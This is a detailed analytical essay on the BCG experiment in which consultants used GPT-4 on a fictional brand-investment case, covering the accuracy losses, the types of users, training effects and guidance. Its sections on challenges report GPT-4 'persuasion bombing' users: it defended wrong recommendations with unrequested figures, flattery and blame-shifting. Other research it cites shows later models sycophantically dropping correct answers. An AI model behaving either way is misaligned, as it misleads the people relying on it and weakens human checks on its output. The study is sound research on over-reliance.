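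Memos from the control group scored 5.86 on average, compared with 6.90 for the GPT only group (about 18% higher) and 7.33 for the GPT + overview group (about 25% higher). The improvement was less consistent than on the shoe tasks. The article's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen memo from the GPT only group would outscore one from the control group about 66% of the time, and a memo from the GPT + overview group would do so about 71% of the time. The corresponding figures for the shoe tasks were 93% and 98%.

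The working paper called this score "recommendation quality" and reported that GPT-4 raised it whether or not the recommendation was correct. The name could mislead, because a recommendation to invest in the wrong brand is a poor one however well it reads. The 2026 article kept the same grades but renamed the measure "subjective coherence quality" and stated that the graders did not know the right answer.

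Dell'Acqua and colleagues also analysed right and wrong memos separately. Adding their estimated gains to the control group's averages gives these approximate coherence scores.

| | Memos with a wrong brand | Memos with the right brand |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.33 | 5.95 |
| GPT only | 7.10 | 6.68 |
| GPT + overview | 6.77 | 7.45 |

Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored between 6.8 and 7.1, about a point higher than right memos written without it. The exact figures are uncertain, because only 20 people in the control group chose a wrong brand and the scores differ between versions of the paper. In the working paper's version of the same analysis, the wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored slightly lower, at 6.7 and 6.9, but still higher than the control group's right memos.

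This comparison does not isolate GPT-4's effect on a person's writing. Many of the consultants who were wrong with GPT-4 would have been right without it, and they may have been better writers than the 20 who were wrong unaided. The researchers adjusted for each person's coherence score on the assessment task, which should remove some of that difference but perhaps not all.

Among memos written without AI, good presentation was a weak sign of a right answer, since right memos scored about 0.6 points higher than wrong ones. In the GPT only group, right memos had no such advantage. Combining memos from people with and without GPT-4 makes the problem worse, because a high score then makes it more likely that the writer used the model, and writers with the model were more than twice as likely to have chosen a wrong brand (34.8% compared with 15.5%). A manager who read only the memos and selected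 the most convincing ones could easily choose a wrong answer because it was better presented.

To catch such a mistake, the reviewer would have to go back to the interview notes and the spreadsheet. Consultants working without GPT-4 needed about 38 minutes to read the material, decide and write the memo, and GPT-4 saved 7 to 11 minutes. If checking the sources takes a reviewer longer than that, the firm saves no time. The experiment did not include review by managers. They may do better than the graders, because they often know the client and can question the author, but they may do worse if they read a memo quickly among many others.

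### What one deliberately chosen case can prove

The designers chose the brand case because GPT-4 failed it, and it was the only main task of its kind in the experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this "an inherent limitation". A critic could go further and argue that they built the drop in accuracy into the design, since giving people a source of wrong answers is unlikely to make them more accurate.

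The calculation above helps to separate what the designers decided from what they discovered. If a share r of consultants follow the model and the rest do as well as before, the loss in accuracy is:

loss = r × (accuracy without GPT-4 − GPT-4's own accuracy)

The designers' choice of case made the part in brackets large, so some loss was almost certain once anyone followed the model. Even a perfect assistant could have added only 15.5 percentage points to the control group's result.

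The designers did not control r, so its value is a finding about the consultants' behaviour. If consultants had checked GPT-4's recommendation against the interview notes and kept to their own view, accuracy would have stayed near 84.5%. The authors reply similarly that participants did worse even though they did not need the model's output to complete the task.

The 19-point loss is therefore a poor guide to other work. If the same 16% to 29% of consultants followed a model that was right 60% of the time, on a case that people got right 84.5% of the time, the loss would be only 4 to 7 points. On a task where the model was more accurate than its users, following it would improve their results, which is roughly what happened with the shoe task. The share of consultants who follow the model might carry over to other tasks better than the loss does, but it would also change with how plausible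 the wrong answer looked and how much experience people had with the tool.

The authors had difficulty finding such a case, but this indicates little about what share of a consultant's work GPT-4 would have got wrong. They were looking for a problem that fitted into a few documents, took less than an hour, and had a single right answer that GPT-4 missed at its first attempt, whereas a real project may depend on facts that nobody has written down or on a conversation with the client.

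Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that even one task beyond a model's abilities can disproportionately reduce overall performance if people rely too much on the model. This is plausible, because a project that recommends the wrong investment may fail even if the rest of the work is good. But the experiment did not measure this effect, since no participant carried out a whole project and the researchers did not estimate what a wrong recommendation would have cost Kleding.

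Other research has also found harm from AI advice, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the brand case. The article cites *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of many experiments, which found that AI tends to help people more with creating content than with making decisions. It also cites *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2024), in which the stronger law students did worse on exams with AI help while the weakest benefited greatly. Psychologists were studying "automation bias", the tendency to accept faulty advice from automated systems, long before language models existed. None of this research confirms the size of the loss in the brand case.

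Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, was not sure that the case had a "correct" answer. Commenting on a follow-up study of the same consultants, he said that a business student might reasonably defend a different approach against a professor's judgement. The working paper includes the instructions for the case but not the spreadsheet or the interviews, so readers can't check by solving the case themselves.

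The control group's results count against this objection. Random guessing among three brands would have been right about 33% of the time, yet 109 of the 129 people working without GPT-4 chose the brand the designers intended. If the evidence had been evenly balanced, their choices would probably have been more divided. Human and GPT-4 scoring also agreed closely, but this shows only that both could tell which brand a memo recommended. The same firm selected and trained these consultants, however, and they might share its assumptions about what makes a good investment, so their agreement does not prove that every competent adviser would choose the same brand.

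Even if Downes is right, GPT-4 still changed what people recommended. The experiment assigned access to the model at random, and consultants who had it were 19 percentage points less likely to choose the brand that most of their colleagues chose without it. If several answers were defensible, that difference would reflect a change of opinion instead of a loss of accuracy.

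## How consultants used and checked GPT-4 in the brand case

About a third of the consultants with GPT-4 recommended a wrong brand for Kleding, while the others found the right one with the same model and documents. Time-stamped records of the consultants' chats give some idea of what the two groups did differently. The researchers also interviewed participants afterwards, according to Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *3 ways to use AI*.

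Two working papers from 2025 analyse these records. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral researcher at Warwick Business School, is the first author of both, and most of his co-authors worked on the original experiment. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* sorts the consultants by how they shared the work with GPT-4. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* examines how GPT-4 replied when consultants questioned its recommendation.

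### From two ways of working to three

In the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described two patterns of use and called both successful. "Centaurs", named after the half-human, half-horse creatures of myth, split the job into parts and gave some to GPT-4. "Cyborgs", named after the human-machine hybrids of science fiction, worked with GPT-4 throughout. The researchers placed the two patterns on a spectrum, based on how closely people combined their work with the model's.

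That scheme did not cover people who handed the whole job to GPT-4. Randazzo and colleagues added a third group, the "self-automators", and distinguished the groups by who decides what needs doing and who decides how to do it. The definitions and shares below come from *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, and the ranking on persuasiveness from Walsh.

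| | Centaurs | Cyborgs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to do | Consultant | Consultant | Mostly GPT-4 |
| Who decides how to do it | Consultant | Often GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-4 |
| Share of the 244 | 14% (about 34 people) | 60% (about 146) | 27% (about 66) |
| Correctness | Highest | Lower than centaurs | Lower than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | About equal to cyborgs | About equal to centaurs | Lowest |
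| Skills gained, according to the authors | Consulting expertise | Skill in working with AI | None |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

The 2025 definition of a centaur is narrower than the 2023 one. A consultant who let GPT-4 analyse the spreadsheet and then wrote the memo alone could count as a centaur under the 2023 definition, but the 2025 definition requires the consultant to do the analysis and ask the model only for limited help. The change matters for the brand case because the analysis was the part that GPT-4 got wrong.

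Centaurs used GPT-4 for general information about a subject, for methods, and for improving text they had written themselves. One of them asked how to calculate an industry's growth rate from 2013 to 2017. GPT-4 replied with a formula, and the consultant did the calculation in Excel instead of giving the model the figures. The usual formula for a yearly rate is:

growth rate = (final size ÷ initial size)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

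A market that goes from 100 to 146 in those four years has grown by about 10% a year. The consultant could check the formula for annual growth in a textbook. The question also did not mention Kleding's brands, so GPT-4 could not have recommended the wrong one.

A cyborg's chat was much longer. Cyborgs broke the problem into steps, had GPT-4 draft or analyse each one, and checked the results. They also added data and asked for a new analysis, and objected when the output conflicted with their own view. On the brand case, a cyborg might ask for each brand's growth, then for a summary of the interviews, then for a new comparison using both. Cyborgs set the goal themselves but often let GPT-4 determine how to reach it. The exchanges described below, in which consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendation, are examples of this approach.

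Self-automators typically put all the data into one or two prompts and accepted what came back. The Institute reports that 44% of them handed in GPT-4's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. So about 29 people, or 12% of everyone who had the model, changed nothing. To make sure GPT-4 would fail, the designers had tested it in almost exactly the way the self-automators used it.

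Self-automators probably did not cause the whole fall in accuracy. Of the 244 consultants, 85 chose a wrong brand. If the centaurs and cyborgs had made mistakes as rarely as the control group, they would account for about 28 of those errors. The 66 or so self-automators would then have made the other 57, an error rate of 87%. If cyborgs made more errors than the control group did, that rate would be lower. Randazzo and colleagues report that GPT-4's replies could confirm cyborgs in a wrong answer even when they tried to check it, so some of the people it misled were working hard on the problem.

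Hila Lifshitz of Warwick, a co-author of both papers, told Walsh that 27% may be too low for office work in general, because these consultants were diligent, motivated and aware that researchers were watching. That is plausible, but Kleding is fictional, and a consultant might have checked more carefully if a real client stood to lose money. The experiment cannot show which influence was stronger.

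Chat logs also don't record what happens outside the chat. A consultant could read the files for twenty minutes, choose a brand, and then paste everything into one prompt to get a well-written memo. In the log, this looks much like handing over the whole task. The time stamps and interviews help distinguish the two, but someone still has to judge which label fits, and one label has to cover everything the person did in the session.

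### Why the centaurs' accuracy is hard to interpret

GPT-4 was assigned at random, but the consultants who got it chose how to use it, so the centaurs' better record may come partly from the kind of people who chose to work that way. A consultant who saw early on how to solve the case had little reason to ask GPT-4 for more than a formula or better wording. Someone who was stuck had good reason to ask for the answer, and would have been more likely to get the case wrong even without GPT-4.

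The interviews suggest other differences. Some centaurs said they had limited their use of GPT-4 to avoid depending on it too much. Others doubted that it was ethical to take credit for text a machine had written. Centaurs in general were cautious about changing how they worked. Such people may also read interview notes more carefully, whatever tool they use.

The researchers could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by comparing centaurs with other consultants who did equally well on the sales-channel question in the assessment task. Results on that question only weakly predicted results on the brand case, so consultants who did equally well on it could still differ a good deal in ability.

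Because there were so few centaurs, luck could also explain a difference between their results and those of the other consultants. Suppose the way of working made no difference and everyone with GPT-4 had a 65% chance of choosing the right brand. A group of 34 would still differ from the other 210 by 17 percentage points or more about one time in twenty, purely by chance. To outperform the others by that much, the centaurs would have needed to be right about 80% of the time. The centaurs also can't have raised the overall figure much. Even if all 34 had been right, the other consultants with GPT-4 would have averaged about 60%, only 5 points below the overall figure.

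The control group provides better evidence for the centaurs' method, and this evidence doesn't depend on sorting the chat logs into types. Consultants were randomly assigned to groups, and those who did the whole analysis without AI were right more often than those with GPT-4. A consultant who never asks GPT-4 which brand to choose can't adopt its choice. An average consultant on this case who did the analysis alone and used the model only for small jobs should therefore be about as accurate as the control group, provided the small jobs didn't introduce errors of their own.

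The best results in the brand case came from centaurs, who worked less closely with AI than cyborgs did, but centaurs may not do best on other tasks. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) used a similar classification for people who predicted events with the help of AI, and there the cyborgs, who worked most closely with it, were the most accurate. The study measured errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over the questions and here multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and a forecast of 80% for an event that occurs scores 4. The nine cyborgs averaged 3.8. The 24 "automators", who left the work to the model, averaged 10.4, which was worse than the AI models alone (5.5).

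The same study found that its cyborgs differed from the other AI users in personal traits. For instance, they scored higher on intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one may be wrong. This strengthens the suspicion that people's way of working partly reflects their personal traits. If so, a company that orders its staff to work like the best group may not get that group's results. Nine people are too few to establish this, but the finding is a reason to run an experiment that assigns the ways of working at random. BCG could have told one group to ask GPT-4 only about methods and wording, and another to work through every step with it.

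The Institute's summary nevertheless recommends that managers encourage people to work as centaurs where errors have serious consequences and as cyborgs where the aim is to generate ideas or persuade. The control group's results agree with the advice on errors, but the brand case doesn't support the advice on persuasion, since the centaurs' memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more often right.

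The self-automators ranked low for persuasiveness, whereas on the shoe tasks, consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text got better grades. A memo to Kleding's chief executive had to support its choice with evidence from particular documents, so there may have been more for a consultant to add. But this comparison, too, is between people who chose how to work, and those who stopped after one prompt may simply have made less effort.

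### What the consultants learned

Randazzo and colleagues also claim that the three groups developed different skills. Centaurs deepened their knowledge of consulting because they did the analysis themselves and asked the model specific questions when they needed a method. Cyborgs kept their existing expertise but added little to it. They became better at solving problems with AI, which the researchers call "newskilling". Self-automators improved neither their consulting knowledge nor their ability to work with AI.

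The typology is least secure in what it claims consultants learned. The main task lasted at most an hour, and the experiment ended with a survey and an interview. Consultants did not take a second test without GPT-4, which would have been the obvious way to find out whether they had learned a method or only used it once. The consultant who asked for a growth formula may have remembered it afterwards, or may have already known it and wanted a reminder. Cyborgs' long and varied chats show that they could try many kinds of prompt, but their lower accuracy raises doubts about how well they had learned to judge the replies.

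The claim about self-automators is easier to believe over a longer period. Someone who gives every analysis to a model gets no practice at analysis, and junior consultants are supposed to learn the job by doing it. Randazzo and colleagues consider delegation reasonable for routine work, tight deadlines or problems that the model handles well, and Lifshitz also named low risk as a condition. But a new employee may need expertise to judge whether the model handles a problem well, and delegating the work prevents them from acquiring that expertise.

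### How consultants challenged GPT-4's answers

*GenAI as a Power Persuader* looks more closely at consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output before relying on it. According to the training provider Skills4Good AI, they checked facts, exposed inconsistencies, or disagreed with the model directly. In the brand case, a consultant might ask where a sales figure came from, point out that the recommendation conflicted with an interview, or argue for a different brand.

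Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports a sample of 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Skills4Good AI reports a sample of 244, with 132 attempts at validation. The figures probably refer to different things. If 72 people had written all 4,339 prompts, each would have written about 60 in a session that averaged less than half an hour, or one every 28 seconds. Spread over all 244 consultants, the total comes to about 18 each, which is far more realistic. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues also report nearly 5,000 exchanges for the 244 in Fortune (2026). The researchers most likely searched everyone's chats and found 72 people who had challenged GPT-4.

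On that reading, only three in ten consultants with GPT-4 questioned its output in the chat. Even if all 72 of them were cyborgs, half of the cyborgs never did so, although the paper lists validation among the typical cyborg practices. Others may have checked the answer against the spreadsheet or the interviews without telling the model, which the logs would not show. But a consultant who found a mistake that way would often have had reason to raise it with GPT-4.

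### How GPT-4 replied

The researchers found that when a consultant challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it usually gave more arguments for that recommendation, and the arguments became more forceful as the consultant persisted. They call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, adds that the replies contained large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

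Walsh describes three stages, which can be illustrated with the invented example from the previous section. One brand has grown by 12%, but a manager explains in an interview that the growth came from a single order. GPT-4 recommends this brand, and the consultant asks whether the growth will last. In the first stage, the reply gives more figures in the brand's favour, perhaps its margins or the size of its market. The consultant then mentions the single order. In the second stage, the reply is more emotional, with an apology, a compliment to the consultant for spotting the problem and a promise of more careful analysis, but it still recommends the same brand. The consultant objects again, and in the third stage the reply combines a show of calculations, a restatement of the logic and friendly language about what "we" can achieve together.

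The consultant's only important question is whether the recommendation still stands if the order won't be repeated. A reply that doesn't recalculate growth without the order hasn't answered that question, but a busy reader may think it has because the reply is long and full of figures.

The researchers classified GPT-4's replies using three categories from Aristotle's theory of rhetoric. Ethos, an appeal to the speaker's credibility, includes apologies that present an error as minor and displays of careful calculation. Logos, an appeal to logic, includes comparisons that present the data as favourable to the original conclusion. Pathos, an appeal to emotion, includes praise for the user and talk of partnership. One reply in the pathos group assured a consultant, "You are correct in your assessment".

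In another real exchange, a consultant challenged GPT-4, and it answered, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers treat this as ethos, because the apology makes the model appear reliable while the rest of the sentence shifts responsibility to the user. That is a fair description if the consultant had already pasted in the spreadsheet, because the reply is then false and avoids the question. But if the consultant had pasted only the interview notes, GPT-4 was right, and the reply was useful because the consultant could then supply the figures and ask again. A coder therefore has to read the earlier messages to decide whether the reply was a tactic or a correct report of missing data.

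"You are correct in your assessment" is likewise a concession if GPT-4 then changes its recommendation, and flattery if it doesn't. Whether the conclusion changed is therefore the most important thing to record, and coders can establish it with much less interpretation than they need to tell ethos from pathos.

### Whether this was persuasion, and whether it worked

Downes, who also doubted that the brand case had a single correct answer, explains the replies more simply. He thinks language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, which is usually by giving their reasons. He also considers the rhetorical categories and the 2023 model dated.

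His explanation fits some challenges better than others. If a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify a recommendation, a reply that argues for it is what the consultant requested. But if the consultant points to an interview that contradicts the recommendation, a good answer would either explain why the interview doesn't matter or change the conclusion. The case for persuasion bombing would be strongest if GPT-4 defended its recommendations as often when given specific contrary evidence as when asked for reasons in general.

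Lifshitz goes further and attributes the replies to design. She told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness", to get people to start using them and keep coming back. Developers train models on human judgements of which replies are better, and this may reward confident and flattering text. But chat logs record only what the model wrote, so nobody can tell from them which part of its training produced that behaviour, or whether OpenAI wanted it.

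The apparent escalation could be a selection effect. A consultant who gets a satisfactory correction has no reason to object again, so the conversations that reach a third challenge will mostly be those in which GPT-4 had not given way to the first two. GPT-4 would seem stubborn in those conversations even if it had conceded in many others. There can't have been many of them. If 72 people made 132 attempts, they averaged fewer than two each, and at most 30 could have made three or more.

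Skills4Good AI writes that the pattern held "without exception" across the 132 attempts. If that is accurate, GPT-4 never corrected itself, and the objection about selection is much weaker. The claim is hard to reconcile with BCG's statement that consultants could reach the right answer by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through better. They may both be true, because asking for a new analysis differs from challenging the old one. A model that has just written a recommendation takes that text into account in its next reply, and a consultant who starts again with a narrower question may avoid its influence. Still, a training provider's web page is not enough support for a claim of 132 out of 132.

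Walsh does not report how many of the 72 consultants ended up accepting GPT-4's brand, and that figure alone would not show how often the replies changed a consultant's mind. If the 72 did as well as the other consultants with the model, about 47 of them recommended the right brand. If fewer did, the replies may have persuaded some of them, but people may also question a model most when they are unsure of the answer themselves. The replies could have done harm even if more than 47 were right, because the consultants who objected may have been the better analysts. To measure the effect, researchers would need to randomly assign whether the model answers an objection by defending its recommendation or by neutrally listing the evidence on both sides.

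Randazzo told Walsh that people may give in because a reply persuades them or because they are worn down. Someone persuaded by a bad argument needs better evidence, while someone tired of arguing may only need permission to stop and decide alone. According to Walsh, Lifshitz concludes from the study that the practice of keeping a "human in the loop", in which a person reviews an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, "is compromised". That is too strong a conclusion from one model and one case designed to mislead that model. Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, and a reviewer can check the model's output without conversing with it.

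### Later models often give way

Later research has found a weakness that seems to be the opposite of persuasion bombing. Many language models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models abandoned their own answer for one the user proposed. They switched 56.1% of the time on average when the user gave a full argument, and 84.5% of the time when the user made a type of casual challenge that the paper calls a "sure rebuttal".

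The wording of the challenge made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model released after GPT-4, switched its answer in 37.6% of cases after a full argument, 17.4% after a shortened one and 4.2% after a user just stated a different answer. Given the same full arguments, GPT-4.1 switched in 36.2% of cases and its smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, in 74.6%.

A model that gives way when challenged is no better than one that holds out if its original answer was right. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) documents conversations in which GPT-4o-mini gave a correct answer, then dropped it after persuasive arguments for a false one. To test whether the model was only being polite, the researchers asked the original question again without the arguments, and it still gave the false answer. These are selected examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

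The persuasion finding doesn't apply to language models generally, because several later models often defended themselves less strongly the more users objected. But these results don't contradict what the researchers saw in GPT-4's chats. The model was different, and so was the task, which involved long documents and a recommendation that took several steps to reach. Many of the consultants' challenges may also have been requests for clarification or justification, with no rival answer for GPT-4 to adopt. GPT-4o-mini's low rate of switching after a bare statement suggests that even a later model can keep its answer when the user gives no argument.

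Stubbornness and sycophancy create the same practical problem for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right. Suppose a model keeps its answer when challenged. How much more confident should the user be? Probability theory gives a formula:

odds of being right afterwards = odds before × (chance of keeping a right answer ÷ chance of keeping a wrong answer)

If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and the model keeps 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones when challenged, then the odds that the answer is right rise to 3 to 1 when the model keeps it. If the model keeps the same share of both, whether 90% or 20%, the odds stay even and the user has learned nothing. A challenge in the chat is informative only to the extent that the model keeps right and wrong answers at different rates, and a user can rarely know how large that difference is.

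The researchers' practical advice therefore holds despite the doubts about their explanation. In Harvard Business Review (2026), they recommend checking a model's output outside the conversation with it. In the brand case, every consultant had a file containing the interview notes. Reading the notes took longer than asking GPT-4 whether it was sure, but their contents didn't depend on how the consultant phrased the question.

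## Whether training and guidance prevented the errors

Training did not prevent the errors and may have added to them. BCG trained about half of the consultants who had GPT-4, and it warned those with the brand case about the model's reasoning. The interview notes also exposed GPT-4's mistake, so a careful consultant could have caught it. Even so, 60.0% of the trained consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who got the model without instruction.

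### What the overview taught

The researchers call the training a "prompt engineering overview". Prompt engineering means wording instructions so that a model gives better replies. According to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Ethan Mollick helped prepare the training, which consisted of videos and documents on effective ways to use GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues describe a crash course of about 30 minutes in three phases, "tell, show, and do". Consultants heard about good practice, saw it applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the assessment task they had just finished without it.

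The training differed by assignment. Consultants with the brand case learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems and saw an example of it failing at reasoning. Their training also included a warning against relying on it heavily for such work. BCG mentions no similar warning for the shoe group. The main text of the 2026 article omits the warning, so readers could easily take the brand-case result as evidence about prompting lessons alone.

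The practice phase may have weakened the warning. These consultants had just spent up to an hour on Kleding's sales channels, and could then watch GPT-4 answer the same question almost at once. If the answer looked good, they began a very similar case having just seen the model appear to succeed. BCG doesn't report how well GPT-4 did on that question, or whether anyone told the consultants the right answer. Without feedback, they could learn to use GPT-4 without learning to recognise its mistakes.

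### A small gain and a possible loss

Both AI groups used the same model, so the difference between them is the effect of the overview. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

| | GPT only | GPT + overview | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 5.68 | 5.86 | +0.18 | 0.014 |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to last question | 60.6 | 64.9 | +4.3 | 0.14 |
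| Brand case: correctness | 70.6% | 60.0% | −10.6 points | 0.08 |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 30.9 | 26.2 | −4.7 | 0.02 |
| Brand case: coherence score (1–10) | 6.90 | 7.33 | +0.43 | 0.10 |

The gain on the shoe tasks was small: 0.18 points out of 10, about an eighth of what access to GPT-4 itself added. It was similar when GPT-4 or the design experts did the grading, though the evidence was weaker (p between about 0.05 and 0.07). Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the result shows the importance of the overview, which is a generous reading of such a small gain.

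BCG writes that trained consultants did "considerably worse" on the brand case than untrained ones, but doesn't mention how uncertain this is. The difference is about 13 extra wrong answers among the 125 trained consultants. Allowing for sampling error, the counts are compatible with any effect of training from a gain in accuracy of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 22.

Even so, that range excludes the gain of about 14 points that training would have needed to bring accuracy back to the control group's level. So the experiment gives good evidence that this course failed to protect people from the errors, but only weak evidence that it made their accuracy worse. The claim of harm is more striking, but it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

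BCG designed each version of the training for the task that followed, and only the brand group's version is known to have included a warning. The results therefore don't show that the same training helps inside the frontier and hurts outside it.

### Why training might have backfired

Candelon and colleagues at BCG wonder whether consultants overestimated their ability to use GPT-4 "precisely because they'd been trained". This is plausible, since half an hour of instruction can make people feel competent before they are. But neither BCG nor the academics report a measure of confidence. The working paper mentions a survey after the task, where consultants could have been asked how sure they were of their answer.

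A consultant might distrust GPT-4 in general, as the course advised, and still be overconfident that their own well-written prompt had made its answer reliable. A stronger warning about the model would then do little good, because the consultant would think it applied to less skilled users.

Copying may also explain why the trained consultants were less accurate. In the 2023 version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer two explanations for why these consultants kept more of GPT-4's output. The training may have taught them to get replies that needed less editing, or it may have raised their trust in the model and made them more willing to give up their own judgement. Only the second explanation would account for the lower accuracy.

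However, the copying data come from the shoe tasks, where consultants took a different version of the course and those who copied more tended to get better grades. The working paper's discussion refers to these data when it says that consultants who did badly with GPT-4 tended to adopt its output blindly. To support that claim for the brand case, the researchers would need to compare the brand each consultant recommended with the brand GPT-4 had recommended to that person. Similar wording is a poor substitute, because a consultant who chose the right brand alone and had GPT-4 write the memo would also score high on retainment.

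The coherence scores give some support to the more favourable explanation. Among consultants who chose the right brand, the trained consultants' memos scored about 0.8 points higher than the untrained consultants' memos (p = 0.007). The trained consultants seem to have learned how to get better text from the model. The comparison is imperfect because training may have affected who chose the right brand.

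The groups differed most clearly in time. After adjustment for background and for speed on the assessment task, trained consultants finished the brand case about 6.5 minutes sooner than untrained ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). In the unadjusted results, accuracy also fell as time did, by roughly two points per minute. The GPT only group finished 6.8 minutes sooner than the control group and scored 13.9 points lower on accuracy. The GPT + overview group finished 4.7 minutes sooner than the GPT only group and scored another 10.6 points lower.

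Haste may not have caused the errors. The pattern is less regular after adjustment, at about 3 points per minute for the first step and 1.5 for the second, and some consultants may have finished early because they had accepted GPT-4's choice of brand and had no reason to keep reading. Trained consultants had also practised with the tool, so they may have saved some of the time that others spent learning how it worked. The researchers could have tested the role of haste by requiring some consultants to stay for the full hour, just as they kept the shoe group for its full 90 minutes.

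The course may also have changed how consultants divided the work with GPT-4. The working paper lists giving the model a persona, breaking a task into steps and asking it to check its output as typical practices of cyborgs, the consultants who worked with GPT-4 throughout. If the overview taught these techniques, it encouraged consultants to use GPT-4 for the analysis, where relying on it was risky in this case. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues note in Fortune that asking the model to check its work did not always protect consultants from errors. Counting the cyborgs and centaurs among trained and untrained consultants would show whether the course had this effect.

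These explanations can all be true at once. A consultant who feels skilled with GPT-4 is more likely to ask it for the decision, finishes sooner as a result, and keeps more of its text. The experiment can't separate the effects of the prompting lessons, practice and warning, because the course combined them. The warning may have prevented some errors while the rest of the course caused others.

### What the junior consultants proposed

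After the experiment, the researchers asked participants how the risks of GPT-4 might be managed. Katherine Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and her colleagues reported the answers in a 2024 working paper, *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*. Companies have often relied on junior staff to teach their seniors about new technology, because juniors are closer to the daily work and have fewer habits to unlearn. Earlier researchers thought the main obstacle to this was seniors' fear of losing status. Kellogg and her colleagues examined whether the juniors' advice would be sound.

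MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes interviews conducted in July and August 2023 with 78 junior consultants who had one to two years of experience and had used GPT-4 on the Kleding problem. The interviewers asked whether using generative AI might create challenges in working with managers, who had five or more years of experience, and how to deal with those challenges.

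The juniors expected managers to worry about whether the output was accurate, explainable, and relevant to the client's situation. MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) reports that the juniors suggested that managers review the prompts and replies, and that each team agree on when the model was reliable enough to use. They also proposed training users to validate results, and using AI to improve what people had written instead of having it write from scratch.

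Kellogg and colleagues call these "novice" tactics and criticize them on three grounds: the juniors did not understand the technology's capabilities deeply enough, they tried to change people's behavior when they could have changed the system, and they focused on single projects when some risks need action by the whole company or the model's developer. For example, the juniors would train users to validate results, while experts would prefer a model that links to its sources. The juniors would also have people write the first draft, whereas experts would have leaders choose uses in which errors are tolerable.

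The wording of the questions probably influenced the answers. Someone asked about working with a manager will naturally talk about the manager and the project. Junior consultants also can't redesign GPT-4 or negotiate with OpenAI, so they were unlikely to suggest that first. Lifshitz, a co-author, acknowledges in the press release that people who work at project level are likely to look for solutions there.

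The study compared the juniors' ideas with expert recommendations but did not test whether either set prevents mistakes. The Decoder, a news site about AI, says the juniors' advice is not necessarily wrong and that they seem to understand the basic pitfalls. It criticizes them for offering too little system-level advice and relying too much on subjective judgement.

The two sets of ideas can be compared on the brand case, where the error is known. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. A link to its source would only have led the consultant to a spreadsheet with the right numbers. Using GPT-4 only where errors are tolerable would have ruled it out for the investment decision, but that advice would not have helped anyone who had already decided to use it. Starting from human work, as the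 juniors preferred, would probably have helped more, because the control group, which did the analysis unaided, was the most accurate of the three.

The value of their other proposals depends on how they are carried out. A manager who read the prompts might notice that a consultant had never asked about the interviews, an omission that would be hidden in a polished memo. Validation helps mainly when it is done outside the chat. The team can agree on when the model is reliable only if it already knows which tasks fall inside the frontier.

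The researchers' criticism is stronger when applied to a whole company. When a consultant catches a mistake on one project, it helps the next team only if somebody records it. Kellogg and colleagues therefore recommend incident reports, shared libraries of prompts that work, and regular evaluation of the model. They also want companies to press developers to state their systems' limits and correct misleading output. With these measures, a company could accumulate knowledge about where a model fails, which no single user can do.

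### What better guidance would contain

Lifshitz, quoted by Warwick Business School, says that senior professionals "require proper training" and can't simply follow their juniors. Given the results of BCG's course, "proper training" needs defining. Candelon and colleagues think it must address the cognitive biases that lead people to over-rely on AI. The Institute wants companies to teach people to exercise judgement and to recognise that polished output is not the same as sound reasoning. Both aims are sensible, but the brand group had already heard a similar caution.

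A general warning about GPT-4 is hard to follow when it does some parts of a task well and others badly. GPT-4 was bad at choosing a Kleding brand but good at presenting the choice, so "don't rely on it heavily" was the wrong advice for half of the memo. Useful guidance would tell consultants to read the interviews and the spreadsheet, write down a brand and the evidence for it, and only then use GPT-4 to help with the text. The centaurs worked in a similar way, but this approach would lose some of the time that GPT-4 saved.

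A company can also build a pause for thought into the tool, so that it doesn't depend on people remembering their training. Kellogg suggests to MIT Sloan that software could display the uncertainty in a model's answers, or show users questions that make them think before they begin a chat. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which the 2026 article cites, gives the second idea some support. It found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance. That research predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that such features would work with a model that can generate arguments for its answer. Displaying uncertainty would help only if the uncertainty was higher when the model's answer was wrong.

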